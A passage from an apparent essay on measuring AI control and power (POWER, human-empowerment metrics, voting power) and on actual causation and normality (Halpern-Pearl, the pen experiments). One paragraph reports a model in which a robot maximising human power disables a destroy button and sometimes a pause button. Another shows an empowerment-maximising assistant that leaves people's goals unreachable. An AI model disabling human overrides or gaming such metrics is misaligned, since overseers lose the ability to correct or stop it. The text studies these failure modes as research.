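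A reader of the post objected that fixing the strategies creates "a whole new complex problem of inferring strategies". Only Turner's second idea requires finding out what the other players will do. The reader accepted that linking POWER to Nash equilibria solves part of this problem. It solves nearly all of it in a two-player constant-sum game with known goals, because each player's equilibrium payoff is exactly what it could guarantee against a hostile opponent, so Turner's two ideas give the same value (1/2 in the coin game). Other games can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and real supervisors may not play any of them. An evaluator then needs evidence about how people behave, and the accuracy of the POWER figure depends on that evidence.

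Turner has since pointed out that multi-agent POWER does not try to capture the advantage of committing first. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who tears off the steering wheel has fewer options but may force the other driver to swerve. In a note on a later copy of Stavrianos's post, Turner also warns that treating reward functions as an AI's goals is a misconception about how training works. This does not affect the theorem, but it means the reward function used in training is weak evidence about which goals to average over.

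### Human power, habits and norms

POWER assumes an agent that always picks the best action. People make mistakes, follow habits and rely on others to follow rules. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure with these limits built in, so that an AI system, which they call the robot, could aim to increase human power without knowing what anyone wants. A person's power in their measure is

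W = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of V^ζ,

where V is the probability that the person would attain a goal if they pursued it. They recommend ζ = 2. Someone who can bring about any of k results for certain has log₂ k bits.

The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliable control. Someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If ζ were 1, both would have 1 bit.

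Suppose a human operator gives the commands at the floodgate. The operator can achieve "closed" with probability 1 and "open" with probability 0.97, so power is log₂(1 + 0.97²) = 0.96 bit. If the operator presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, the probabilities fall to 0.903 for "closed" and 0.873 for "open", and power falls to 0.66 bit. Empowerment stays at 0.90 bit because it is a maximum over all ways of choosing, including those of an operator who never presses the wrong button.

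Heitzig and Potham include social norms in their model of human behaviour. In the model, a person acts partly from habit, which may reflect norms, and partly by choosing actions that seem likely to work, with better actions more probable but not certain. The person also has fixed beliefs about what other people will do. To find V, the robot combines this behaviour with its own best estimate of how the others will act. For example, a pedestrian can cross a road because drivers nearly always stop at a red light. Under a worst-case test, the pedestrian lacks this ability because any driver could ignore the light.

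The model keeps one worst-case assumption. The person plans as if the robot will take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption because it gives the robot a reason to make binding commitments, which increase what the person can plan to achieve. They do not defend it as realistic. Human limits also affect how many options the robot offers. For ζ = 2 and a person whose choices have rationality parameter β, the best number is about e^β − 1, or 19 options when β is 3. With more options, the person would make so many mistakes that power would fall, whereas a robot maximising empowerment would keep adding options.

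In a test of the approach, a locked door in a small grid world separated a human from a goal the robot did not know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham's follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), derives the formula from axioms. For instance, adding an unreachable goal must not change a person's power, and power across two unconnected situations must equal the sum of the power in each. Together with five other conditions, these axioms require the formula to be the logarithm of a sum of terms, each raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1. V becomes a discounted probability, so goals that can be reached sooner count for more. In place of the detailed psychology, the formula can use any model of how people would act for each goal they might have.

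Because the robot's help counts towards human power, raising this measure can give the robot a reason to disable human overrides. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings it disables the destroy button, since destroying the robot would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless the human is too likely to use either button or depends too much on the robot. Heitzig and Potham also warn that inaccurate but "convenient" models of human behaviour could lead to wishful thinking. A robot that overestimates how well people cope would also overestimate their power.

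Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how this family of measures relates to empowerment. They connect the two through what they call goal revelation, the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the goals are mutually exclusive and equally likely, a person who can reliably attain them must reveal a lot about which one they have. The amount revealed can't exceed the person's empowerment, so high attainment guarantees some empowerment.

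The converse is not guaranteed. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps. An assistant can connect seven switches that have nothing to do with those goals. The person can then flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant instead lets the person's actions reach the goals, empowerment is 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave all four goals out of reach. Goal revelation has a different fault, which also appeared in the floodgate example with swapped wires. Exchanging the results of two goals leaves goal revelation unchanged, at 0.9 bit in their example, but reduces the person's chance of getting what they want from 90 per cent to zero.

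Those cases are built to make the measures disagree, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared them in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. The state with the highest empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8 per cent of environments. The measures tend to rise and fall together, but an evaluator can't substitute one for another to find where an agent has most control.

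### Voting power before and after behaviour is known

Political scientists and lawyers had already argued for decades over whether to use observed behaviour when measuring power. Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965 measured a voter's power by how often the vote would be decisive, so that the motion passes if the voter says yes and fails if the voter says no. They treated all patterns of votes as equally likely, while their critics want to use the patterns that actually occur.

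Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal decide by majority. Ann's vote is decisive exactly when Ben and Cal disagree. They disagreed in 10 of 100 past votes.

| Ben | Cal | Is Ann decisive? | Equal weights | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| no | no | no | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Ann's power is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.1 with the observed weights. Both figures are her average control over the motion if her vote doesn't influence the other two. Her worst-case control is 0, because Ben and Cal might agree, and her control is 1 when they disagree.

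The best argument for equal weights is that they measure the rules, which usually outlast the people voting under them. Banzhaf studied a county board in New York State whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, with 16 needed to pass a motion. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without two of them. The members with 3, 1 and 1 votes could never be decisive, whatever anyone's opinions were, and counting patterns shows this before any vote takes place. Measures based on observed behaviour can also give absurd results. If Ann, Ben and Cal always agreed, none of them would ever be decisive, so the observed measure would give each of them zero power even though their committee always gets its way.

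However, equal weights assume that every voter tosses a fair coin independently of the rest, so they are not a neutral expression of ignorance. Small departures from this assumption can greatly change the probability that a voter is decisive. In an electorate of a million and one, a voter is decisive if the other million split evenly. With fair coins, this has a probability of about 1 in 1,250. If each of the others votes yes with probability 0.51 instead, it is less than 1 in 10⁸⁰. Someone deciding whether to spend a day campaigning needs evidence about voters to know which probability is closer to the truth.

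However, voting records alone can't provide that evidence. Suppose Ben and Cal always vote alike, while Ann votes yes or no at random. If Cal copies Ben, changing Ben's vote also changes Cal's, so Ben's average control is 1. If they merely share opinions, changing Ben's vote doesn't affect Cal's. Ben is then decisive only when Ann opposes Cal, so his average control is 0.5. The voting records look the same in both cases, so measuring Ben's power requires a causal model of why he and Cal agree.

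The equal-weights figure is therefore suited to writing rules, such as how many approvals an AI system's commands should need, while the observed figure is suited to predicting what a particular system will bring about. Multi-agent POWER assumes fixed strategies, so like the observed figure it becomes less reliable when behaviour changes. For example, the floodgate supervisor vetoed 2 per cent of openings from an AI that had so far chosen sensibly. If the AI began to open the gate recklessly, the supervisor would presumably veto more often, and an average control of 0.97 would overstate what the AI could do.

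## Defaults and normality in theories of actual causation

The measures of control so far describe what an agent could bring about, but after a flood, people usually want to know whether the AI's command caused the gate to open that night. We can test this with a formal definition of actual causation, by changing something about what happened and checking whether the outcome disappears. Such a definition needs a rule for which changes count, just as a measure of control needs a rule for which background conditions count. One influential rule is to consider only situations that are normal enough.

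### Why the but-for test fails when a backup is waiting

Lawyers call the counterfactual test of causation the but-for test. The example of the two assassins who aimed at the dictator showed that this test can fail when a backup is waiting. Halpern and Hitchcock model a similar case in which an assassin poisons a victim's drink, and the victim drinks it and dies. A backup would have poisoned the drink if the assassin had not. Philosophers call this preemption because one cause preempts another that would have been enough by itself.

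A causal model of the case needs four variables. Assassin is 1 if the assassin poisons the drink, Ready is 1 if the backup is prepared to, Backup is 1 if the backup does so, and Death is 1 if the victim dies. Then:

Backup = (1 − Assassin) × Ready

Death = max(Assassin, Backup)

Death equals the larger of Assassin and Backup, so one poisoner is enough. In the actual case, Assassin and Ready are 1, Backup is 0 and Death is 1. If we set Assassin to 0, Backup becomes 1 and Death stays at 1, so the assassin fails the but-for test.

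The test also fails when two sufficient causes both operate. If lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire, the forest would still have burned if either one had been absent.

A standby veto creates the same difficulty. Suppose a strict supervisor on duty would veto any opening of the floodgate. The AI chooses "close" and the gate stays shut. The AI's choice did not cause this by the but-for test, because the supervisor would have kept the gate shut anyway.

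### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of 2005 keeps the but-for idea but allows the test to take place in altered circumstances. Most of the definition consists of limits on the alterations. It applies to the endogenous variables, meaning those that have equations in the model. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
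- **AC2.** We can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find a different value x′ for X and values w for W such that:
  - (a) the outcome does not happen if we set X to x′ and W to w;
  - (b) the outcome still happens if we set X to x, even if we also set any of the variables in W to their values in w and any of those in Z to their actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

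The definition needs AC3 because X can stand for several variables at once. Without AC3, "dropping a match and sneezing" would be a cause of the fire. Z contains the variables on the path from cause to outcome, and W contains the rest. AC2(a) is the but-for test, except that it allows changes to the variables in W. AC2(b) limits those changes to ones that leave the outcome in place as long as the cause is present.

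In the poisoning case, the assassin's act meets every condition:

1. The assassin poisoned the drink and the victim died, so AC1 holds.
2. Put Ready and Backup in W and hold them at their actual values, 1 and 0. If we now set Assassin to 0, Death is max(0, 0) = 0, so AC2(a) holds.
3. If Assassin is 1, Death is 1 whatever the backup does, so AC2(b) holds.
4. The candidate cause is a single variable, so AC3 holds.

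The backup's readiness is not a cause. The death depends on it only if we set Assassin to 0, because then nobody poisons the drink if the backup isn't ready. That meets AC2(a). But AC2(b) lets us return Backup to its actual value of 0, and with Assassin also at 0 the victim survives even though the backup is ready. The backup never poisoned the drink, so her readiness had no path to the death.

By the same reasoning, the AI's choice of "close" is a cause of the floodgate staying shut. If we hold the veto at its actual value, "not used", and change the command to "open", the gate opens. Yet with the strict supervisor on duty, the AI had no control over whether the gate opened. A standby override can therefore remove an agent's control over an outcome even when the agent is still a cause of it.

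Recent work mostly uses a simpler version by Halpern, which *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) sets out. In this version, the variables in W must keep their actual values, which makes AC2(b) unnecessary. In the paper's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. *Causality Without Causal Models* concedes that fixing variables in this way can look ad hoc, but defends it as a way to isolate one causal path by holding everything off that path fixed.

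Under the modified definition, by contrast, neither the lightning nor the match alone is a cause of the forest fire, but the two together are. If the lightning is held at its actual value, the fire burns whether or not the arsonist drops the match. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts this definition to explain outcomes in probabilistic models, and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) handles Suzy and Billy in the same way. Both the original and modified definitions use only the equations and what actually happened, which is too little information.

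### The same equations with different verdicts

Suppose an assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind and does not use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was nothing for it to neutralise. But compare the equations:

Fire = max(Lightning, Match)

Survival = max(No poison, Antidote)

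Every variable is 1 in both cases. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must classify the antidote and the match the same way. Under the original definition both are causes, and under the modified one each is part of a joint cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, since two cases are isomorphic when they differ only in the names of the variables.

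The poisoning with a backup also has a counterpart. Two bodyguards stage a rescue to look like heroes. One puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the other adds poison only once the antidote is in. The victim lives. Here Poison = Antidote and Survival = max(Antidote, 1 − Poison), so the equations have the same form as those for the two assassins. If we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under both versions of the definition. Most people, though far from all, disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

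People can also agree on every equation and still disagree about causes. For example, they disagree about whether a neighbour who failed to water some flowers caused them to die. Something besides the equations must influence their judgments.

### Adding a normality ordering

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller observed in 1986 that when people imagine how an event could have been avoided, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, built this into the definition of actual causation. His example is a man who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually bad traffic, and gets home at 6:10 instead of 6:00. Leaving at 5:20 would also have got him home on time, but we say that the traffic made him late. The idea that causes are departures from a default goes back to Hart and Honoré's work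 on causation in the law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* notes.

Halpern and Hitchcock add a normality ordering to the causal model. They define a world as an assignment of a value to every endogenous variable, and the ordering specifies when one world is at least as normal as another. This relation is reflexive and transitive. Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, which is different from being equally normal.

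They then add one requirement to AC2(a). The altered world in which the outcome disappears must be at least as normal as the actual world. They call an altered world that meets both parts of AC2 a witness, because it demonstrates that the candidate is a cause. (The word has another use in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, where the witnesses are the side variables held at their actual values.)

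To build an ordering, they start from the default value of each variable, the one we would assume if we knew nothing more. One world is more normal than another if some of its variables have more typical values and none have less typical ones. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. Lightning, dropped matches, poison and antidotes are all untypical, which separates the two cases:

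| Candidate cause | Actual world | Witness before the new requirement | Is it normal enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | lightning, match, fire | no lightning, no match, no fire | yes, it is more normal |
| Antidote | no poison, antidote, survival | poison, no antidote, death | no, the worlds are incomparable |

The lightning and the match are both causes of the fire, but the antidote is not a cause of the survival. Neither is the assassin's change of mind, because it would need the same witness. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this last verdict especially counterintuitive. Halpern's earlier version ranked every pair of worlds, so it had to rank a world with a needless antidote as more normal than one with a poisoning and no antidote to reach the right verdict on the antidote. They consider that ranking less natural than leaving the two worlds incomparable.

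For the staged rescue, Halpern and Hitchcock rank the ways in which one variable can depend on another, as well as the values themselves. On values alone, the witness would seem more normal than the actual world, because the poison is present in both and only the actual world has the unusual antidote. But the bodyguard in the witness adds poison without waiting for the antidote, which is murder and so less typical than faking a rescue. The witness is therefore less typical in how the bodyguard behaves and more typical in lacking the antidote, so it is incomparable with the actual world and the antidote is not a cause.

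With the strict supervisor, this has the awkward consequence that whether the AI caused the outcome depends on how routine the human check is, even though the AI and the gate behave identically either way. The AI's choice of "close" counted as a cause because of a world in which the AI chose "open" and the supervisor did nothing. Vetoing is the supervisor's job, so that world contains a lapse of duty that the actual world doesn't. If opening and closing are equally typical commands, the lapse makes the altered world less normal than the actual one, and the AI no longer counts as having caused the gate to stay shut. If strict supervisors are unusual, however, the altered world can include a lenient one without being less normal, and the AI's choice is a cause again.

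An ordering of worlds by normality may also be too large for anyone to hold in mind. Five yes-or-no variables give 32 worlds, which can be ranked without ties in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2012) proposes that a causal model's equations usually supply most of the ordering. If head injuries cause headaches, an injury with a headache is more normal than an injury without one, other things being equal. People would then need to remember only the exceptions.

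The worlds that this theory ranks by normality leave out the exogenous variables, which keep their actual values. In the floodgate model, Power and Veto are exogenous, so the ordering would not rank a power cut against a normal night. To choose the backgrounds for conditional control by normality, an analyst has to rank complete descriptions that include the exogenous variables. Halpern and Hitchcock call these "large worlds" and suggest that other applications may need them.

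### Better and worse causes, and the oxygen

Most outcomes have several causes, but people asked for the cause usually name one. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this by treating causation as a matter of degree and comparing the candidates' witnesses. A candidate may have many witnesses, and its best is one that no other exceeds in normality. The more normal a candidate's best witness is compared with its rivals' best witnesses, the more willing people should be to call that candidate the cause.

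A match lit in the open air starts a fire. The fire needs both the match and oxygen, so Fire = min(Match, Oxygen), where min takes the smaller value. Without the match there would have been no fire, and the same is true of the oxygen. Both are causes under the original definition. The relevant worlds, from most to least normal, are:

| World | Match | Oxygen | Fire | Which candidate it could support |
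|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | no | yes | no | the match |
| Actual world | yes | yes | yes | |
| No oxygen | yes | no | no | the oxygen |

The world without the match is at least as normal as the actual world, so the match is a cause. The world without oxygen is less normal than the actual world, so it can't serve as a witness, and the oxygen is only a necessary condition for the fire. If the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the normality ranking changes and the oxygen becomes a cause. The chemistry is the same in both places, and in both the oxygen is a background condition that the person with the match did not choose.

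The ordering can also make a cause weaker as its consequences become more remote. In another of their examples, a match ignites a cask of rum, the fire destroys a ship, the ship's insurer suffers a large loss, and a ruined executive kills himself. The suicide depends on the match only if there is rum nearby, other flammable material on board, insurance with that particular company, and an unstable executive, so the best witness for the match has to keep all four unusual conditions. The best witness for the insurer's loss needs only the unstable executive, so it is much more normal, and the loss is a better cause of the suicide than the match. The match is weaker because it relied on more unusual circumstances, which is close to the idea of stability, and not because of the number of steps or the distance.

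Comparing the normality of other worlds with that of the actual world creates a problem for things that reliably work. A referee put a case to Halpern and Hitchcock in which unusually heavy rain falls, a dam holds, and a town escapes a flood. If dams typically hold, a world in which this one breaks is less normal than the actual world, so the theory does not count the dam's holding as a cause of the town staying dry. They reply that what is typical of a dam can depend on the weather, and a break would not be unusual in such heavy rain. The reply works, but the analyst has to notice that it is needed. Otherwise, a safeguard counts as less of a cause of safety the more dependable it is.

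### The senses of "normal"

"Normal" can describe what happens frequently. It can also describe what follows a moral rule, a law or an institution's policy, whether or not people usually obey it. In a third sense, a heart or an engine is normal when it works as it is supposed to. Halpern and Hitchcock let one normality ordering represent any of these senses, partly because people easily shift from one to another. Less than a century ago, for example, teachers often made left-handed pupils write with their right hands, treating the majority's habit as a rule.

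At the floodgate, the three senses can give different answers:

| Event | By frequency | By rule | By proper functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | abnormal | no rule applies | abnormal |
| Supervisor vetoes a dangerous opening | abnormal | normal | normal |
| Supervisor lets a dangerous opening pass | normal | abnormal | abnormal |

Suppose the AI orders a dangerous release of water, the supervisor doesn't veto it, and the valley floods. If we judge normality by frequency, a veto would have been unusual, so the supervisor's inaction is only a background condition of the flood, like oxygen in a fire. But if the rules required a veto and we judge normality by them, a veto would have been more normal than the inaction, which therefore counts as a cause. An analyst who sets aside vetoes as "abnormal" because they are rare is judging by frequency an event that the rules may require.

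Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, object to putting both kinds of normality into a single ranking. They use probabilities for what tends to happen and separate norms for what ought to happen. If a professor usually takes a pen he isn't allowed to take, their model can give the act a probability of 0.7 and add a much lower figure for how often it should happen. The second figure doesn't affect the model's predictions, but an analyst can substitute it for the first to examine how things should have gone. In the floodgate case, this approach would record both that the supervisor vetoes 2 per cent of openings and that the supervisor is supposed to veto every dangerous one.

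Even in the statistical sense, whether an event is normal depends on which cases someone chooses to compare it with. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* gives the example of Jane, who eats lunch at her desk nine days out of ten but is at a café today because someone invited her. Her absence from her desk is unusual for a weekday, but it happens every time she accepts an invitation. A veto might likewise be rare among all openings but common among openings during a storm warning.

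### The pen experiment

In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested whether rules affect ordinary judgments about causes. In their story, the receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk, which administrative assistants are allowed to take but professors are not. Professors often take them anyway, and the receptionist has repeatedly emailed them about it. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

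The problem would not have arisen if either Professor Smith or the assistant had left a pen behind. But on a scale from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement), people on average agreed that the professor caused the problem (2.2) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2). Halpern and Hitchcock explain the difference by the witnesses. In the professor's witness he obeys the policy, while in the assistant's she doesn't take a pen she was allowed to take and he still breaks the policy.

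The experiment had 18 participants, all undergraduates, according to Bebb and Beebee. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated it in 2010 using a scale from 1 to 7, and found average ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The gap was still statistically significant, but it had shrunk from 3.4 points to about 1.5, and participants on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the professor caused the problem. When the researchers changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant's conduct was the same in both versions, so the result supports the view that people compare candidate causes.

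Many later studies have found the same effect with other stories, and Bebb and Beebee count it among the most robust findings in experimental philosophy. Frequency does not explain the effect. In 2009, Roxborough and Cumby told participants that professors always took pens and assistants never did, and participants still tended to say that the professor, not the assistant, caused the problem.

### A measure of causal strength

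A ranking of witnesses gives an order but no numbers. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose a formula for how strongly people will regard an event C as the cause of an outcome when one other factor, A, was also present. They suppose that people imagine cases with and without C, and that the more normal C is, the more often they imagine it happening. When they imagine C absent, they check whether it was necessary for the outcome. When they imagine it present, they check whether it would have been sufficient even if other things had varied. The strength of C is then

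P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

Here P is the chance of imagining something, which rises with how frequent it is and how closely it follows the rules. If the outcome needs both C and A, C was necessary, so its necessity is 1. C is sufficient only when A is also present, so its sufficiency is P(A). If either factor would have been enough, C was unnecessary because A was present, so its necessity is 0, and C was sufficient by itself, so its sufficiency is 1.

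| | Outcome needs both factors | Either factor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of C | 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A) | P(C) |
| If C is more normal | strength falls | strength rises |
| If A is more normal | strength rises | no change |

Suppose a permitted act has a P of 0.8 and a forbidden one has a P of 0.2. In the original pen story, the professor's strength is 1 − 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the assistant's is 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If both may take pens, each has a strength of 1 − 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. The professor's strength falls and the assistant's rises, as their ratings did in the replication.

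Earlier experiments had found three of the four effects in the table. The fourth was a new prediction that breaking a rule should make someone seem *less* of a cause when either factor is enough for the outcome. Icard and colleagues tested this with stories, including one in which Billy and Suzy both enter a room and set off a motion detector. They varied whether the detector needs one person or two, and whether Billy is supposed to be there. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. Another experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules.

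| Kind of norm | Structure | Norm broken | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency | both needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency | either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Each experiment recruited 480 people online, of whom 426 and 370 passed the comprehension checks. The predicted reversal appeared in both. It is smaller than the familiar effect, but it is strong evidence against one popular explanation, that people call someone a cause because they want to blame them. If people wanted to blame Billy, they should rate him higher whether the detector needs one person or two. Blame may still play some part, since breaking a rule raised the rating less in the one story with a good outcome, where the characters start a car.

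The reversal is also hard to explain by ranking witnesses. When one person is enough to set off the detector, the witness for Billy as the cause is a world in which the room is empty. If Billy is not supposed to be there, his absence makes that world more normal, which should strengthen the case for calling him the cause. Icard and colleagues leave open whether Halpern and Hitchcock's framework could accommodate the result. Their own formula has been worked out only for two factors with simple equations, and the experiments did not directly test whether people sample imagined cases in the way the formula requires.

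They compared the formula with several older measures, including ΔP, which is the same subtraction as average control. When an outcome needs both factors, ΔP equals P(A) and does not depend on how normal C is. So average control at the floodgate is 0.97 whether the AI's command follows its instructions or violates them. This makes average control a poor predictor of whom people will call the cause, but a suitable measure of capacity, because forbidding an AI to open the gate does not make it less able to open it.

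### Objections to normality

Critics worry that normality would make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on context and vague. Halpern and Hitchcock accept all of this for actual causation and deny that it matters. On their view, the equations represent what is objective. Given a suitable set of variables, there is a fact about what would happen if someone intervened on them, and the normality ordering doesn't change it. Judgments of actual causation come afterwards and serve a practical purpose. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that this purpose is to find the best thing to correct, and getting professors to obey the policy against taking pens is a better remedy than stopping assistants from taking them. People can also argue about the choice of defaults, as when a lawyer has to defend one in court.

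Bebb and Beebee describe a drawback of letting norms affect what counts as a cause. If the department had allowed professors to take pens and forbidden assistants to, the same two people could have taken the same two pens, but the assistant would have been the cause of the problem. Someone who thinks causation is a relation in the natural world, like distance, will find this absurd. A neutral concept also has practical uses. A court may need to know what harm a defendant's negligence caused before deciding whether the defendant is culpable, and it can't do so if culpability has already affected the answer. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge a related limit. Their account requires the relevant norms to be identified before the causes, so it can't use a norm such as "don't cause problems".

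A defender of the neutral concept still has to explain the experiments. Bebb and Beebee describe two possible explanations. The psychological process behind the judgments may be faulty, or people may be reporting which cause is worth mentioning rather than which events were causes. Bebb and Beebee argue that the existing experiments do not settle the matter, because whether a process counts as faulty depends on what one already thinks causation is, and the usual questions aren't designed to separate what people believe from what they find relevant to say.

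One clear advantage of the neutral concept for judging AI systems is that a policy change alone does not alter the AI's apparent role in an outcome. When normality counts, an operator that rewrites its policy so that the AI may open the gate at will makes the AI's openings more normal and shrinks its apparent role in any flood, even though nobody has changed the software or the gate. Investigators should therefore establish what depended on the AI's command before asking what was normal.

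Other critics think that better causal models make defaults unnecessary. Halpern and Hitchcock supply an example themselves. In the case of the needless antidote, we can add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

Neutralised = Poison × Antidote

Survival = max(1 − Poison, Neutralised)

The antidote now fails AC2(b), for the same reason that the backup assassin's readiness did. The victim's survival depends on the antidote only if we put poison in the coffee. If we then return Neutralised to its actual value of 0, the victim dies despite the antidote. The original definition gives the right verdict without normality, and they call this solution "arguably preferable".

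Adding the variable does not resolve the staged rescue, because there the antidote really did neutralise poison and so still counts as a cause of survival. Halpern and Hitchcock can add a variable for the second bodyguard's intentions, but they still have to rank fraud as more normal than murder. They conjecture that extra variables can always account for atypical dependence between the existing ones, though the new variables may not correspond to anything real.

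Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer's 2017 chapter *Cause without Default* makes the best-known case against the idea that causal models need defaults. Among other things, it restricts which models are apt, meaning suitable for identifying causes. The variables in an apt model should have only values that we are willing to take seriously. If nobody takes seriously the possibility that the air contains no oxygen, an apt model of an ordinary fire does not include that possibility, so the question of whether oxygen caused the fire does not arise.

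Bebb and Beebee reply that this condition also makes causal claims depend on us, because what people are willing to take seriously is a fact about people. That seems right, and it suggests that part of the dispute is over whether the judgment about normality belongs in the ordering or in the choice of variables. What makes a model apt is also unsettled, and McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* treats it as a separate problem for anyone who analyses causation with such models.

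Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, is more pessimistic about both approaches. He argues that normality orderings face counterexamples and predict conflicting intuitions where people's judgments are firm. He concludes that causal models are useful for representing causal structure but can't provide a complete theory of what caused what. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* instead makes defaults a basic component of every causal model, alongside the variables and equations. It aims for a theory whose verdicts stay the same when the modeller changes the set of variables. This would remove one source of arbitrariness but require a default for every variable.

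The newest work has mostly developed the definition in other directions. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) bases it entirely on how judgments of actual causation can help in learning a causal model, and covers models whose equations leave some outcomes to chance. Its definition gives the usual verdict that Billy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter. A department's policy on pens plainly matters when deciding whose behaviour to correct, but it's hard to see why it should matter for learning a causal model.

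An engineer who uses a normality ordering for the floodgate has to state that using the veto is abnormal, and the dam's designers can then object. This is a practical advantage over the apt-model approach, and assuming that the veto is not used has the same advantage over writing Gate = Command.

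## Stability across backgrounds, and graded control

An engineer and a dam's designers may disagree about whether a veto is abnormal, but they can agree about what the gate does when somebody uses one. Stability builds on facts like the gate's behavior. A causal link is stable to the extent that it would still hold under different background conditions. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls stable links "insensitive", and the psychologists who later tested his account call them "robust".

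### The rock and the scratched nose

Woodward took the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets one candidate a job, the person who would have had that job goes elsewhere, and so on. These people meet different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children eventually die, so their deaths depend on the letter. A death can depend in the same way on a close-range shot through the heart, but that shot would have killed in almost any circumstances. The letter leads to a particular person's death only if a long series of unrelated events also happens, such as a great-grandfather staying in a bar for a certain length of time. Woodward says every audience laughed when he told them that the letter caused the deaths.

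When an effect depends on a cause, two counterfactuals are true:

- **Cause present:** if the cause happened, the effect would happen.
- **Cause absent:** if the cause did not happen, the effect would not happen.

On the usual theory of counterfactuals, the cause-present claim is trivially true once both events have happened, so the but-for test uses only the cause-absent claim. Woodward also asks whether the cause-present claim would still be true if the background changed.

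Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. It would also have shattered on a colder day, in a light wind, or if she and the bottle had both been ten feet to the right. In another version, Billy holds the rock and has promised to throw it if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch just as it depended on Suzy's throw in the first version, but it would not depend on the scratch if Billy were absent or had promised nothing. It therefore sounds odd to say that scratching her nose broke the bottle. Explaining the promise makes this sound less odd because it divides the link between the scratch and the shattering into steps that are each more stable than the whole.

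Woodward argues that people care more about the stability of the cause-present claim than that of the cause-absent claim. For example, no large meteor hit him, and he wrote his essay. If one had hit him, he would not have written it, yet it seems wrong to say that the absence of a meteor caused the essay. The cause-present claim here is that he would write that very essay if no meteor hit him. This claim is unstable, because it would have failed if he had missed one useful conversation. The cause-absent claim, that a meteor would have stopped him, holds in nearly all circumstances.

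Now suppose that a meteor did hit him, so that the two claims swap roles. Nobody would object to saying that the meteor stopped him from writing the essay, even though he could easily have failed to write it without the meteor. The same two counterfactuals can make a causal claim sound natural or odd, depending on whether the stable one describes what follows from the cause.

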